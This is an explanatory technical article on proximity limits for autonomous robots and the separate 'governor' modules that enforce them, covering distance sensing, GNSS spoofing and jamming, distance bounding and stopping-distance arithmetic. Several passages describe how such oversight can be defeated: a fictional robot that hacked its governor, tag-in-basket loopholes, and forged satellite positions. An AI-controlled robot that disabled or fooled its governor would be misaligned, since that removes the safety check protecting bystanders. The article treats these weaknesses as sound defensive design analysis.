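# Proximity limits on autonomous robots and the governors that enforce them

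## What is a proximity limit, and what does a governor do?

A proximity limit is a rule that a robot must stay within a set distance of a person or a place. A governor is the module that enforces the rule. It is separate from the controller, the system that decides how the robot moves, and it can override, stop or disable the robot whatever the controller commands. The controller may be a few hundred lines of hand-written code, a neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model that turns spoken requests into movements. The governor's job is the same in each case and much smaller than the controller's. It measures how far the robot is from the person or place and stops it before it exceeds the limit.

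One example of a robot with a proximity limit is a small motorised cart that follows its owner home with the shopping. It must stay within 7.6 m (25 feet) of the owner, a distance that also appears in Arizona's law on such machines. Its top speed is 2 m/s, a little faster than most people walk. Braking slows it by 1.5 m/s every second, so a stop from full speed takes about 1.3 s. Braking begins only after a 0.3 s delay, while the sensors take a reading, the governor processes it and the brakes respond. The cart's estimate of its distance from the owner can be wrong by 0.3 m in either direction. With these five figures (limit, speed, braking, delay and position error), an engineer has most of the information needed to work out whether the cart will stay within its limit.

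### Keeping in and keeping out

The cart has a keep-in limit, which means it must not leave an area, in this case a circle around its owner. A robot lawnmower that stays on its lawn obeys the same kind of limit. A keep-out limit is a rule that a robot must not enter an area. For example, a camera drone may have to stop short of an airport's airspace. People usually call either boundary a geofence if coordinates or a distance define it and there is no physical barrier.

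Any distance needs a reference point to measure from, and it matters a good deal whether that point can move. The lawnmower's is fixed, because the lawn stays where it is. For a moving one, the everyday machine is a small motorboat. Since April 2021 the U.S. Coast Guard has required operators of recreational boats under 26 feet to use an engine cut-off switch, usually with a cord that ties the operator to it. If the operator falls overboard or strays too far from the switch, the cord pulls free and the engine stops. Once someone reattaches the cord, the boat will start again. This is a complete proximity governor without a line of software: the length of the cord sets the limit, tension does the measuring, and a dead engine is the result. (There is a wireless version too, a fob that the operator carries, but it reacts to being under water and so does not measure distance at all.)

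Some machines use both kinds of reference point. An Ecovacs support page on steering its robot mowers by remote control, updated in January 2026, mentions a garden boundary and a Bluetooth distance limit that applies during remote control. If the user steers the mower out of the garden and back, the Bluetooth limit for mowers outside the boundary stays in force until the user leaves remote control and enters it again.

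Only the robot can break a proximity limit measured from a fixed point, but if the limit is measured from a moving person, that person can break it too. An owner who runs for a bus will soon be more than 7.6 m from a stationary cart, and the cart's brakes can't prevent this. Much of the difficulty with proximity limits comes from the person's ability to break them.

Keep-out limits can also have moving reference points. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the safety of a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. The network's aircraft would have to stay inside a geofence, which is a keep-in limit fixed to the ground, while obeying a keep-out limit that moves with the lead aircraft.

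### Measure, compare, act

A governor runs a short loop, many times a second.

The governor first measures the distance from the robot to the reference point. The cart might do this by exchanging radio signals with a tag in the owner's pocket. The reading is never exact. With an error of up to 0.3 m, a reading of 7.4 m could mean that the cart is really at 7.1 m, within the limit, or at 7.7 m, beyond it. There may also be no reading, because the tag's battery has died or a wall is in the way. Designers therefore often add a heartbeat, a signal that one part of the system sends at short intervals. If the heartbeat is missing, the governor stops the robot.

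Next the governor compares the reading with the trigger distance, which is shorter than the limit because a robot can be within its limit and already certain to exceed it. A cart 7.5 m from its owner and rolling away at 2 m/s is still within its limit, but no brake can stop it in the remaining 10 cm. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft at exactly the minimum safe separation that is closing too fast to slow down in time. It satisfies every constraint at that instant but will still collide. The governor therefore has to act on where the robot will end up, and a trigger distance is the simplest way to do that.

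Drones on sale today have such a margin. In *Virtual stick control disengages with NEAR_BOUNDARY before reaching DistanceLimit*, a thread on the developer forum of the drone maker DJI, Glass asked about the buffer zone in which a program loses control of the drone before the drone reaches its set maximum distance. DJI's support staff replied that the size of the buffer depends on the aircraft but is usually 30 m. That figure is only a help desk's rule of thumb, but it suggests that the margin for a fast drone can be several times the size of the cart's entire permitted circle.

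Usually the distance is below the trigger, so the governor does nothing and the controller's command goes to the motors unchanged. If the distance is at or beyond the trigger, the governor imposes a fallback, such as braking, returning, landing or cutting the power. A good fallback ends in a safe state, a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm. A cart braked on a pavement is usually in a safe state, but a drone in mid-air has to land to reach one.

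Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It keeps an unverified controller safe by monitoring it in operation and switching to a verified fallback when it strays from safe behavior. A governor can also intervene gradually. A safety filter is a governor that changes a command as little as necessary, choosing the command closest to the controller's from all those that keep the limit. If the controller orders the cart to drive away from its owner at full speed, a filter might slow it to half speed for a while, then to a crawl. A governor that cuts power would let the cart run at full speed up to the trigger and then stop it abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues chose a filter for their flight test because it interferes less with the task and intervenes more smoothly.

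### Why the governor is separate from the controller

Telling the controller to stay close would be simpler than adding a governor, but nothing else in the machine would catch the controller's mistakes. Suppose the cart runs on a language model, and its instructions forbid it to go more than 25 feet from its owner. For the limit to hold, the model has to take that instruction into account at every step, get the distance right, and put the instruction above any later request that conflicts with it.

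A check in the controller's own software is firmer. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any destination more than 7.6 m from the owner, whatever the model proposes. But the code runs on the same computer as everything else, so if that computer freezes while its last motor command is still in force, the check stops working and the cart keeps moving.

*UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* describes commercial drone geofences as software that typically shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so the geofence fails when the autopilot does. The paper is by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, NASA engineers who built Safeguard, an independent geofencing unit for drones. It adds that most geofences get their position only from satellites, whose signals can weaken, or bounce off buildings and arrive late. Running the geofence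 on a separate computer adds little protection if it uses the same wrong position as the autopilot.

A governor in the full sense has its own processor, its own way of measuring distance and a relay in the motors' power line. When the relay opens, the motors lose power, and no command from the controller can restore it. Many designs don't meet this definition. For example, a separate unit that only sends a warning to the autopilot still needs a working autopilot to turn the aircraft round. Dill and colleagues let the operator choose whether the signal goes to the remote pilot, to the autopilot or to relays that cut the power, and only the relays work whatever state the controller is in.

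Separating the governor from the controller also makes it easier to prove that the robot will respect the limit. Nobody can test a complicated controller in every situation it might meet. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A governor that compares one number with another is small enough for engineers to examine completely. If the governor is sound and can stop the robot, the quality of the controller matters little for this one limit, which is the main argument for building robots this way.

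### Where the word comes from

The original governor regulated speed. In 1788 James Watt fitted one to his steam engine, adapting a device that millwrights had long used in windmills. The engine spun a pair of weights, which swung outwards as it sped up and reduced the flow of steam. Watt's governor adjusted the speed continuously, so the modern device most like it is the safety filter, while a governor that cuts the power is more like a fuse.

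Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, named their module after Watt's governor and built a prototype in simulation. The module was designed to sit between the decision-making of an armed military robot and its actuators, and to block any use of lethal force that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The layout is the same as the cart's, but its task is far harder than that of a proximity governor, which only has to establish whether a distance is too large. The ethical governor's task depends on telling combatants from civilians, and Arkin and colleagues had to assume that other parts of the robot would one day do that reliably.

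Many people will know the term from fiction such as Martha Wells's Murderbot novels, whose narrator is a part-human security robot with a "governor module" in its head. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) compares the module with real research on governors and quotes its distance rule from the first book, *All Systems Red*: the narrator had to stay within a hundred metres of at least one client at all times, "or it would fry me". This is a keep-in limit with several moving reference points, and the robot has to stay near only one of them. A real governor blocks motion that would break the limit, whereas Wells's module punishes the robot, which works only if the robot minds being punished.

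In a later novel, the narrator explains that dead clients don't count, since otherwise a robot could kill one and carry the body around to stay within its limit. The shopping cart has a similar loophole. If its owner drops the radio tag into the cart's basket, the measured distance stays at zero for the rest of the day, and the governor will pass every command. The governor measures only the distance to the tag, so it can't detect whether a responsible adult is carrying it.

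Wells's narrator is free because it has hacked its governor module, which illustrates a real drawback of keeping the governor separate. Slocombe and Dennis distinguish a module that shapes all of a machine's thinking from a separate one that vetoes some of the results. The separate module is simpler to run and check, but someone can detach it and the machine will still work normally. They also remark that a constraint the machine itself can remove is not much of a constraint. Designers of a real robot can address this by giving the controller no way to write to the governor, though an owner could still physically remove the governor.

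### What the limit is for

People impose proximity limits for two purposes, and it helps to keep them apart.

One purpose of a proximity limit is to contain failures. Dill and colleagues describe the fly-away hazard, in which a drone enters a forbidden area or leaves its authorised range, either because of the pilot's actions or because it has lost its position, its autopilot or its radio link. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned military helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington. A limit that holds through such a failure caps how many people the machine can reach. Dill and colleagues also argue that regulators could relax some of the other requirements on a drone that dependably stays over empty fields.

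The other purpose is to keep a responsible person nearby. An owner within 25 feet can see what the cart is doing, hear someone shout at it and reach it in a few seconds. Distance is only a proxy for this, because an owner who is asleep or behind a wall can still be within the limit.

The boat's cut-off cord provides both containment and supervision, because it prevents a runaway boat by requiring an operator at the helm. But a robot can be contained without being supervised. If the cart's owner walks into a shop and the cart stops outside with its brakes on, it won't roll off and hurt anyone, but nobody responsible is near it.

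Whichever purpose it serves, a proximity limit does not restrict what the robot does inside the circle. A radius of 7.6 m encloses about 180 square metres, a little less than a singles tennis court, and the cart can run over a foot or pin a child against a wall there without breaking its limit. Preventing that takes other safeguards, such as collision sensors and caps on speed and force. The Have Leash design pairs its geofence with collision avoidance because the geofence alone would not stop the two aircraft from colliding inside the permitted area. The limit also applies only to the robot's body. Dill and colleagues warn that a drone can stay within its boundary while fast-moving parts break off and land outside, and a cart with a camera and a mobile connection can send pictures of the neighbours anywhere in the world from a metre behind its owner.

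## How does the robot know how far away it is?

The shopping cart's estimate of its distance from its owner is never wrong by more than 0.3 m. That accuracy is hard to achieve on a pavement, and several common ways of measuring distance are wrong by metres.

A robot can find its distance from its owner in two ways. It can determine its own position on the Earth, receive the owner's position by radio and calculate the distance between them. Or it can measure the distance directly, for instance by timing a radio signal. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how vehicles locate themselves, calls these absolute and relative positioning. A robot mower needs only its absolute position, because its lawn has fixed coordinates. The cart would need its owner's absolute position as well as its own, and errors in both would affect the calculated distance.

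Once the robot has its position, comparing it with the limit is simple. For a circle, software checks whether the distance to the centre is less than the radius. For an irregular area such as a garden, the software counts how often an imaginary line drawn outwards from the robot crosses the boundary. An odd number means the robot is inside. Even this takes time on a small computer, though a single circle needs far less arithmetic than a map of restricted areas. In *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021) checked a cheap drone's position against such a map, and each check took about 0.27 s, nearly as long as the cart's entire 0.3 s delay.

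### Satellite positioning

GPS, Europe's Galileo and similar systems work by timing signals from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but the clock is a cheap crystal, and according to Saleh and colleagues such crystals drift enough every second to change the measured distance by hundreds of metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite to solve for its clock error along with its three coordinates. Smaller errors remain from the satellites' orbits and clocks, the atmosphere, and signals that bounce off buildings before they arrive.

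A smartphone's GPS is typically accurate to within 4.9 m under open sky, according to *GPS Accuracy*, a U.S. government page. If the cart and its owner both relied on receivers of that quality, and each was 4.9 m off in opposite directions, the two could appear 9.8 m apart while side by side, and the governor would stop the cart. If the errors were reversed, the cart could be 17 m away and still pass the check. Receivers near each other share some errors, such as those caused by the atmosphere, and these cancel when one position is subtracted from the other. Errors caused by signals reflecting off nearby walls generally don't cancel, because they differ between receivers.

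Satellite positioning is less accurate in streets than under open sky. For *Evaluating Smartphone GNSS Accuracy for Geofenced 6 GHz Operations*, Palathinkal, Nabil and colleagues (2026) collected 14,727 readings from four phone models, because U.S. regulators plan to let some wireless devices use certain frequencies only outside geofenced zones. The figures below are medians of the phone's own estimate of its accuracy, given as the radius within which it had a 68% probability of lying.

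| Setting | Median radius |
|---|---|
| Stationary, hotel car park outside downtown San Diego | 3.8 m |
| Walking, road beside San Diego Bay | 6.75 m |
| Driving, among downtown towers | 10.3 m |
| Walking, 15 m from a campus building | 4.1 m |
| Walking, directly beside the same building | 8.4 m |
| Walking, inside it | 10.3 m |
| Walking, inside a 28-storey hotel | 29 to 48 m, depending on the phone |

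These are the phones' own estimates, which Palathinkal and colleagues did not compare with surveyed positions. Even if the estimates are right, about one reading in three is off by more than its stated radius. A shopping cart spends much of its time beside buildings, where the uncertainty in a single position is larger than the circle the cart has to stay in.

Corrections can shrink the error to centimetres. The best-known method is real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), in which a second receiver at a precisely surveyed spot nearby picks up the same signals. Its measurements contain nearly the same orbit, clock and atmospheric errors as the robot's, so subtracting one set from the other removes most of them. RTK is also more precise because it measures the radio wave itself, which has a wavelength of 19 cm, whereas ordinary receivers time a coded pattern whose elements are 300 m long. Each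 wave looks like the next, so the receiver must work out how many whole waves lie between it and each satellite. A related method, precise point positioning, models the errors using a sparser network of stations and is accurate to decimetres.

These figures depend on a clean signal. In *Smartphone GNSS Booster* (2026), an ordinary phone lying still could not determine the number of whole waves. With an added device that re-radiated the satellite signals to the phone, it succeeded every time, and the three-dimensional error fell from 23.1 cm to 1.1 cm. The positions were calculated afterwards, though, and a governor needs them within a fraction of a second. Errors are larger in cities. A stationary test in *UrbanV2X* (2025), a collection of urban driving data, found a typical (root mean square) error of 15.0 m when RTK used corrections from a public Hong Kong Observatory base station, and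 8.4 m when the corrections came from a nearby roadside receiver. Both errors exceed the cart's limit of 7.6 m, so RTK suits a mower on an open lawn much better than a cart between shopfronts.

### Timing a radio reply

The cart can avoid satellites altogether by exchanging signals with a tag in its owner's pocket. The cart sends a pulse and starts a clock. The tag receives the pulse, waits for a fixed reply time and answers. When the answer arrives, the cart stops the clock. The total is the round-trip time, and whatever remains after subtracting the reply time is the time the signals spent in the air. In that time they covered the distance twice, at the speed of light c, so

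distance = c × (round-trip time − reply time) / 2.

Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a timing error of 1 nanosecond adds or removes 30 cm of travel. The formula halves this, which shifts the distance by 15 cm. At the cart's limit of 7.6 m, the signals are in the air for a total of only about 51 nanoseconds.

The wait in the middle is far longer than that, so small faults in the tag's clock matter. If the tag should wait 200 microseconds and its clock runs fast by ten parts in a million, it will reply 2 nanoseconds early and the measured distance will be 30 cm too short, which is the cart's whole allowance for error. Designers can measure the difference between the two clocks and correct for it. Saleh and colleagues describe an outdoor vehicle system that does this and is consistently accurate to decimetres.

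Ultra-wideband radio, or UWB, is the usual choice for such timing. It spreads each pulse over more than 500 MHz of spectrum, which allows the pulse to be only about 2 nanoseconds long. The receiver can then separate the direct signal from an echo that arrives slightly later. If something blocks the direct path entirely, the receiver may time the echo instead, and the tag will seem farther away than it is because the echo travelled farther.

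Most of the UWB vehicle systems in Saleh and colleagues' survey were accurate to decimetres. Two are closest to the cart's arrangement. In one, a pair of rail vehicles measured the gap between them with no equipment along the track. In the other, an outdoor vehicle tracked a tag on each nearby pedestrian with an error under a metre. When a system relies on fixed radio stations, its accuracy depends heavily on where they are placed, and in one underground car park the error ranged from centimetres to tens of metres. Saleh and colleagues also note that the EU and the US restrict the outdoor use of UWB, so the maker of a pavement robot would have to check those rules.

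### The York experiment

A robot with good ranging may still fail to stop in time. Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, tested this at the University of York with small guided vehicles of the kind that might carry parts around a factory. Under a keep-out limit, the vehicles had to stop before entering a danger zone, which they approached from a range of angles in an 8 m by 8 m laboratory.

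Each vehicle carried a commercial UWB tag that transmitted every 100 or 200 milliseconds. Four receivers, mounted in a square about 2.5 m up, picked up each transmission at different times, and software calculated the tag's position from the differences. The manufacturer stated that 98% of positions were accurate to within 30 cm, so Hodge and colleagues set a virtual stop line 30 cm in front of the danger zone. When the tag crossed the line, a laptop sent a stop command over wi-fi to the small computer that drove the vehicle's motors. One vehicle moved at 0.093 m/s and the other at up to 0.277 m/s, a very slow walking pace. The researchers ran each of nine configurations 50 times.

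| Speed | Tag interval | Other conditions | Stopped in time on all runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 m/s (both vehicles) | 100 ms | none | yes |
| 0.09 m/s | 100 ms | vehicle's computer also running a data server | no |
| 0.09 m/s | 200 ms | none | no |
| 0.09 m/s | 200 ms | perfectly regular transmissions | no, one overrun |
| 0.28 m/s | 100 ms | none | no |
| 0.28 m/s | 100 ms | data server | no |
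| 0.28 m/s | 200 ms | none | no |
| 0.28 m/s | 200 ms | perfectly regular transmissions | no |

Only two of the nine configurations, one for each vehicle and both at the lower speed, kept the vehicle out of the zone every time. In those two, the vehicles stopped an average of 37 and 35 cm short of the zone. The data server caused some extreme overruns by occasionally taking over the processor, and the combination of higher speed and less frequent transmissions caused others.

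The tag's update rate can't explain all of this, because the faster vehicle covers less than 6 cm in 200 milliseconds and needs more than a second to cross the 30 cm buffer. Position error will have used up part of the buffer, and delay between the tag and the motors used up the rest. The laptop was separate from the vehicle, but its stop command ran as a program on the vehicle's own computer and competed with the other programs there. This governor was therefore only partly separate under the definition that requires its own processor and power relay, and the data server exposed its dependence on the vehicle's computer. The cart is about seven times as fast as the quicker York vehicle and would cross the same buffer in 0.15 s.

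Fifty runs without a failure are also weak evidence, because a system that fails on one run in twenty would still pass all fifty about 8% of the time. Hodge and colleagues calculate that they would need 16,369 runs of each configuration to support a safety guarantee, and they present the work as a proof of concept. They also drove a tagged vehicle through a tunnel of cardboard boxes and found no effect on where it stopped. However, cardboard obstructs radio signals only slightly, and they cite other researchers who found that blocked signals made position estimates less accurate. In one earlier test of the same brand of tag, the median error was 23 cm in the middle of the covered area and 74 cm near a corner, where the tag was in view of fewer receivers.

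### Cheaper signals, wires and cameras

Every phone already has Bluetooth, and the strength of its signal can show that the owner is somewhere nearby, but it isn't accurate enough to enforce a 7.6 m limit. In open space the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a quarter of the power means twice the distance. But a body or a bag can also absorb three quarters of the power. An owner 4 m away who turns round, putting their body between the phone and the cart, could then appear to be 8 m away, beyond the limit. Saleh and colleagues rate Bluetooth's accuracy as low, and the Wi-Fi systems they list that rely on signal strength had errors ranging from a metre or two to tens of metres. Bluetooth is more accurate when an array of antennas measures the direction a signal comes from. Two such systems in the survey had errors between roughly 0.3 and 2 m, though both assumed that the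 vehicle's orientation was perfectly known.

A buried wire, by contrast, involves no distance measurement. The owner of a robot mower lays a low-voltage cable round the lawn, and the mower turns back when it senses the cable's signal. The position error is small because the wire is the boundary. GISuser's *How Robot Mowers Find Their Way Around a Yard* (2026), a promotional article for a mower brand that doesn't use a wire, points out that laying one can take a weekend and that a spade can cut it. If the mower stops whenever the signal disappears, a cut wire is only a nuisance. The main drawback for the cart is that the wire is fixed in place, so the boundary can't move with a person.

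Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The formula is the radio one without a reply time, since a wall reflects at once, and errors of a few centimetres are common. A pair of cameras measures distance by geometry. The same object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the shift, in pixels, shrinks as the object recedes:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / shift.

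Because the shift is in the denominator, a fixed error in measuring it causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. If the cameras are 12 cm apart with a focal length of 700 pixels, and the software misjudges the shift by half a pixel, the distance will be wrong by about 9 cm at 3.8 m and about 34 cm at 7.6 m, slightly more than the cart's allowance. A camera pair is therefore least accurate at the distance where the governor has to decide. Heavy rain, snow and fog degrade both cameras and lidar, and ordinary cameras don't work in the dark.

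Recognising the owner is harder than measuring distance. Lidar can locate a pedestrian to within centimetres but can't identify that person as the owner. Cameras can be used to try, but this usually requires a neural network trained to recognise people, which makes the governor too large for engineers to examine completely. Cameras also need a clear view. If the owner goes behind a wall, a radio tag might still report 5 m, but a cart that relies on a camera stops. This is arguably what a limit meant to keep a responsible person nearby should do.

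### Why a distant tag cannot pass for a near one

A thief might fake the owner's proximity to drive the cart away, or an owner might do so to send it to the shops alone. If the cart judges distance by signal strength, a more powerful transmitter will seem nearer. Timing a radio reply helps guard against this because no transmitter can make its signal travel faster than light.

In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum used this fact to build a security protocol called distance bounding. The verifying device, here the cart, sends a random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the tag must immediately answer with a bit that depends on both the one it received and a secret value it fixed beforehand. The exchange repeats many times, and the cart times each answer. A distant tag that waits for the cart's bit will answer too late, so it has to guess, and each guess has an even chance of being wrong. The chance of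 guessing right in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million. Afterwards the tag proves cryptographically that the answers came from it. If the slowest correct answer arrived 50 nanoseconds after the cart sent its bit, the tag was at most 7.5 m away, and it may have been nearer if it was slow to reply.

The tag must reply at once because, in the ordinary formula, the cart subtracts a reply time that it takes on trust. A dishonest tag could reply sooner than it should and appear closer than it is, by up to 30 km if the reply time is 200 microseconds. Distance bounding prevents this by requiring an answer within a few nanoseconds, or by counting any processing time as distance.

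Relaying the signal doesn't help a cheat either, since relay equipment between the cart and a distant tag can only add time. Interference with a well-designed timing system can therefore make the tag seem farther away than it is, or make it disappear, but can't make it seem closer. These errors are the safer kind for a stay-near rule, because delay and jamming make the cart stop needlessly, which has its own drawbacks, but don't let it escape.

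The same property is dangerous for a keep-out rule. Suppose a warehouse truck must stay at least 5 m from anyone wearing a tag. Delay can make a worker 3 m away appear to be 6 m away, and the truck will keep going. Jamming is worse because the truck can't distinguish a jammed tag from an empty aisle. A cart that receives no signal from its owner can safely treat that as a sign that something is wrong, but a truck that detects no tags is usually in an empty aisle, and would rarely move if it stopped every time. A keep-out governor therefore needs positive evidence that the area is clear, such as a regular signal confirming that fixed receivers are working and detect no one, or a lidar scan showing empty floor. The York vehicles were a simpler case because the tag was on the vehicle and the zone had fixed coordinates, so a missing signal could have triggered a stop. Hodge and colleagues list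 that response among their requirements but did not test it.

### Forged and jammed positions

Satellite receivers can't send a signal and time the reply, so physics sets no comparable limit on what a false signal can make them report. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes three kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out the real signal, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing supplies false signals, and the receiver reports the wrong position. Meaconing captures genuine signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere, with a similar result. At Jammertest, an annual event on a Norwegian island where the authorities attack participants' equipment by arrangement, simple receivers repeatedly reported positions in lakes or out at sea.

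Forged positions also occur outside tests. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* describes daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East, often without the user noticing. Unlike a delayed radio reply, a forged position can make the robot seem either nearer or farther than it is, so it can defeat both stay-near and keep-out rules.

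Galileo has gone furthest with a civil defence against spoofing. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since 24 July 2025, adds a digital signature to the data that each satellite broadcasts about its orbit and clock. A receiver with the right software can check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports field tests in which such receivers distinguished genuine messages from altered ones. All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry a tachograph that uses the service. European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also mentions a chip for wearables and asset trackers, a category that would include an owner's tag. The same article says that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. It authenticates the message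 but not the signal's travel time, and a rebroadcast message still carries a valid signature.

A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, will cover the travel time. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted an encrypted ranging signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, the service is due for validation in 2027 and will become operational only after that.

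Both services are too slow for deciding whether the cart should brake now. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!* (2026) measures the availability of OSNMA's authentication codes, for four satellites at a time, over periods of 30 seconds. The cart can travel 60 m in that time. The new service also works after the fact, because the receiver records the signal, waits for the satellite to release a key, and only then extracts the range, as Hackaday's *Defeating Satellite Spoofing With Galileo’s Encryption* (2026) explains. A governor can run authentication in the background and stop the robot when a check fails, but between checks it relies on unconfirmed positions. Even an authentic satellite position is several metres off beside a building.

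IEEE 802.15.4z, a 2020 amendment to the UWB standard, adds a sequence of pulses that both devices derive from a secret key, so that an outsider can't predict the sequence and send it early. This is a considerable improvement, but the light-speed bound applies only to the signal. The receiver still has to estimate the signal's arrival time from faint pulses among echoes. Researchers have made some commercial ranging hardware report distances shorter than the true ones. A designer who relies on the bound has to test the chip as well as the protocol.

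The remaining defence is to compare sensors that fail for different reasons. Two satellite receivers are a poor pair, since the same false broadcast can affect both. A camera and a lidar are little better in fog, which degrades both. UWB and a camera share fewer causes of failure, and the cart's wheel sensors provide a simple check on either. If the measured distance falls from 7 m to 1 m in a tenth of a second, the cart and owner would have to be closing at 60 m/s, which is impossible for a pedestrian and a cart with a top speed of 2 m/s. The governor should then discard the reading and act as if it had no distance measurement.

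Aviation has a stricter version of this, called integrity. The positioning system reports a protection level with each position, a bound that the true error should exceed only with a tiny, stated probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error the task can tolerate, the system warns the user not to rely on the position. Saleh and colleagues cite one set of requirements for locating pedestrians and cyclists near vehicles: an accuracy of 0.2 m in 95% of cases, an alert limit of 0.4 m and a warning within one second. One second is too long for the cart, which covers 2 m in that time at full speed.

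When two working sensors disagree, a stay-near governor should use the larger distance and a keep-out governor the smaller. Averaging the two readings is usually a mistake, because one false reading can move the average across the limit. Using the more cautious reading will stop the robot more often than necessary, but an attacker would have to deceive both sensors at once to get the robot past the limit.

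## How early must the governor act?

The governor has to act at the trigger distance, while the cart is still within its limit. To find that distance, an engineer subtracts from the limit the most the gap could still grow and any error in the measured distance.

### When the reference point stays still

Suppose the owner is sitting on a bench and the cart is driving directly away at its top speed of 2 m/s. For the first 0.3 s after it crosses the trigger distance nothing changes, and it covers 0.6 m. Then the brakes take hold. The cart's speed falls steadily from 2 m/s to zero in 1.33 s, an average of 1 m/s, so it covers another 1.33 m. The distance reading may also have been 0.3 m too short. Therefore

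trigger distance = limit − (speed × delay) − speed² / (2 × braking) − position error

= 7.6 − 0.6 − 1.33 − 0.3, or about 5.4 m.

Driving directly away from the bench is the worst case. A cart that curves or sets off at an angle rolls just as far but ends up no farther from the bench than one driving directly away, so a trigger of 5.4 m is enough for every route.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the same arithmetic in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* to prove that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it brakes whenever the distance left is no more than it would travel while reacting and stopping. A program called KeYmaera checked the proof, which holds for any speed, braking and delay. For the cart, the edge of the circle takes the place of the obstacle.

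That swap creates a problem, though, because of how Mitsch and colleagues measured distance. To simplify the proof, they used the larger of two coordinates, say metres east and metres north. The true distance is never smaller than this, so the measure is cautious for an obstacle but dangerous for a keep-in limit. A cart 7.6 m east and 7.6 m north of its owner would pass the check at a true distance of 10.7 m.

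Each figure in the formula should be the worst that the cart will meet. The delay, for instance, has to include the wait for the next check. The cheap drone that Vagal and colleagues tested takes 0.27 s to check its position. If it runs these checks one after another and crosses the line just after a reading, it flies on for 0.27 s until the next reading and another 0.27 s until the result.

The controller may also be accelerating the cart during the delay, unless the cart is already at top speed. If the cart is doing 1 m/s and gains another 1 m/s every second until the brakes act, it will reach 1.3 m/s and need 0.91 m to stop instead of 0.63 m.

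Braking also varies with the ground. If wet leaves halve the cart's braking, the braking distance doubles to 2.67 m and the trigger falls to 4.0 m. Mitsch and colleagues allow for the worst combination, in which a robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch.

The position error is probably the hardest figure to determine. The proof requires a bound that the error never exceeds, but designers often have only a weaker one, such as the manufacturer's 98% figure for the tags in the York experiment. Mitsch and colleagues point out that the guarantee then becomes probabilistic.

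### When the owner walks away

Now the owner gets up and walks off in the opposite direction at 1.5 m/s. The cart still needs 0.3 s to react and 1.33 s to brake, and the owner covers 2.45 m in those 1.63 s. This reduces the trigger distance from 5.4 m to about 2.9 m. Mitsch and colleagues add the same term to their formula when the obstacle can move, multiplying its top speed by the time the robot takes to react and stop.

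This can happen even with a cart that is supposed to follow its owner, for example if the owner turns back for a dropped glove and the cart keeps heading home. The governor is there for times like this, when the controller does the wrong thing.

The 2.9 m also depends on an assumption about the owner's speed, which the bench example did not need. If the owner jogs at 3 m/s, the trigger distance shrinks to about 0.5 m. At 3.3 m/s, a steady run, it reaches zero. No trigger distance can then guarantee that a cart at full speed will stop in time, so the cart would have to drive more slowly or stay parked.

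If the cart has fallen 4 m behind its owner and speeds up to 2 m/s to catch up, a flat rule of 2.9 m stops it, even though it is driving towards its owner. Mitsch and colleagues had the same problem with their basic rule, which makes a robot stop for an obstacle close behind it even when it could drive away.

A governor that measures direction as well as distance can act later when the cart is approaching its owner. A cart heading straight for its owner covers 1.93 m while it reacts and stops. The owner moves 2.45 m away in the same time, so the gap grows by only 0.52 m, and the trigger distance for an approaching cart is about 6.8 m. However, the governor must also measure direction correctly and assume that the cart can't swing round before it stops.

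### What stopping can guarantee

Subtracting the owner's 2.45 m ensures only that the gap is no more than 7.6 m at the instant the cart stops. An owner who keeps walking could be 9.1 m away a second later. A cart that has stopped inside a fixed circle, by contrast, stays inside it unless someone pushes it out.

An engineer can therefore prove different things in the two cases:

- Fixed reference point: the distance never exceeds the limit.
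- Moving reference point: the distance does not exceed the limit while the robot is moving.

Mitsch and colleagues separate the same two cases for collisions. They prove what they call static safety for stationary obstacles, meaning that the robot never collides with them. For moving obstacles, they prove passive safety, which allows a collision only if the robot is standing still and the obstacle runs into it. The proof's only assumption about the obstacle's behavior is a top speed.

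For the cart, passive safety means that it does not move under its own power while its owner is too far away. This prevents a runaway but doesn't keep a responsible person nearby, which matters for how a limit is worded. Fitting brakes can't ensure that the cart meets a rule to always be within 25 feet of its owner, but a manufacturer can meet a rule that the cart must not drive when it is farther away than that.

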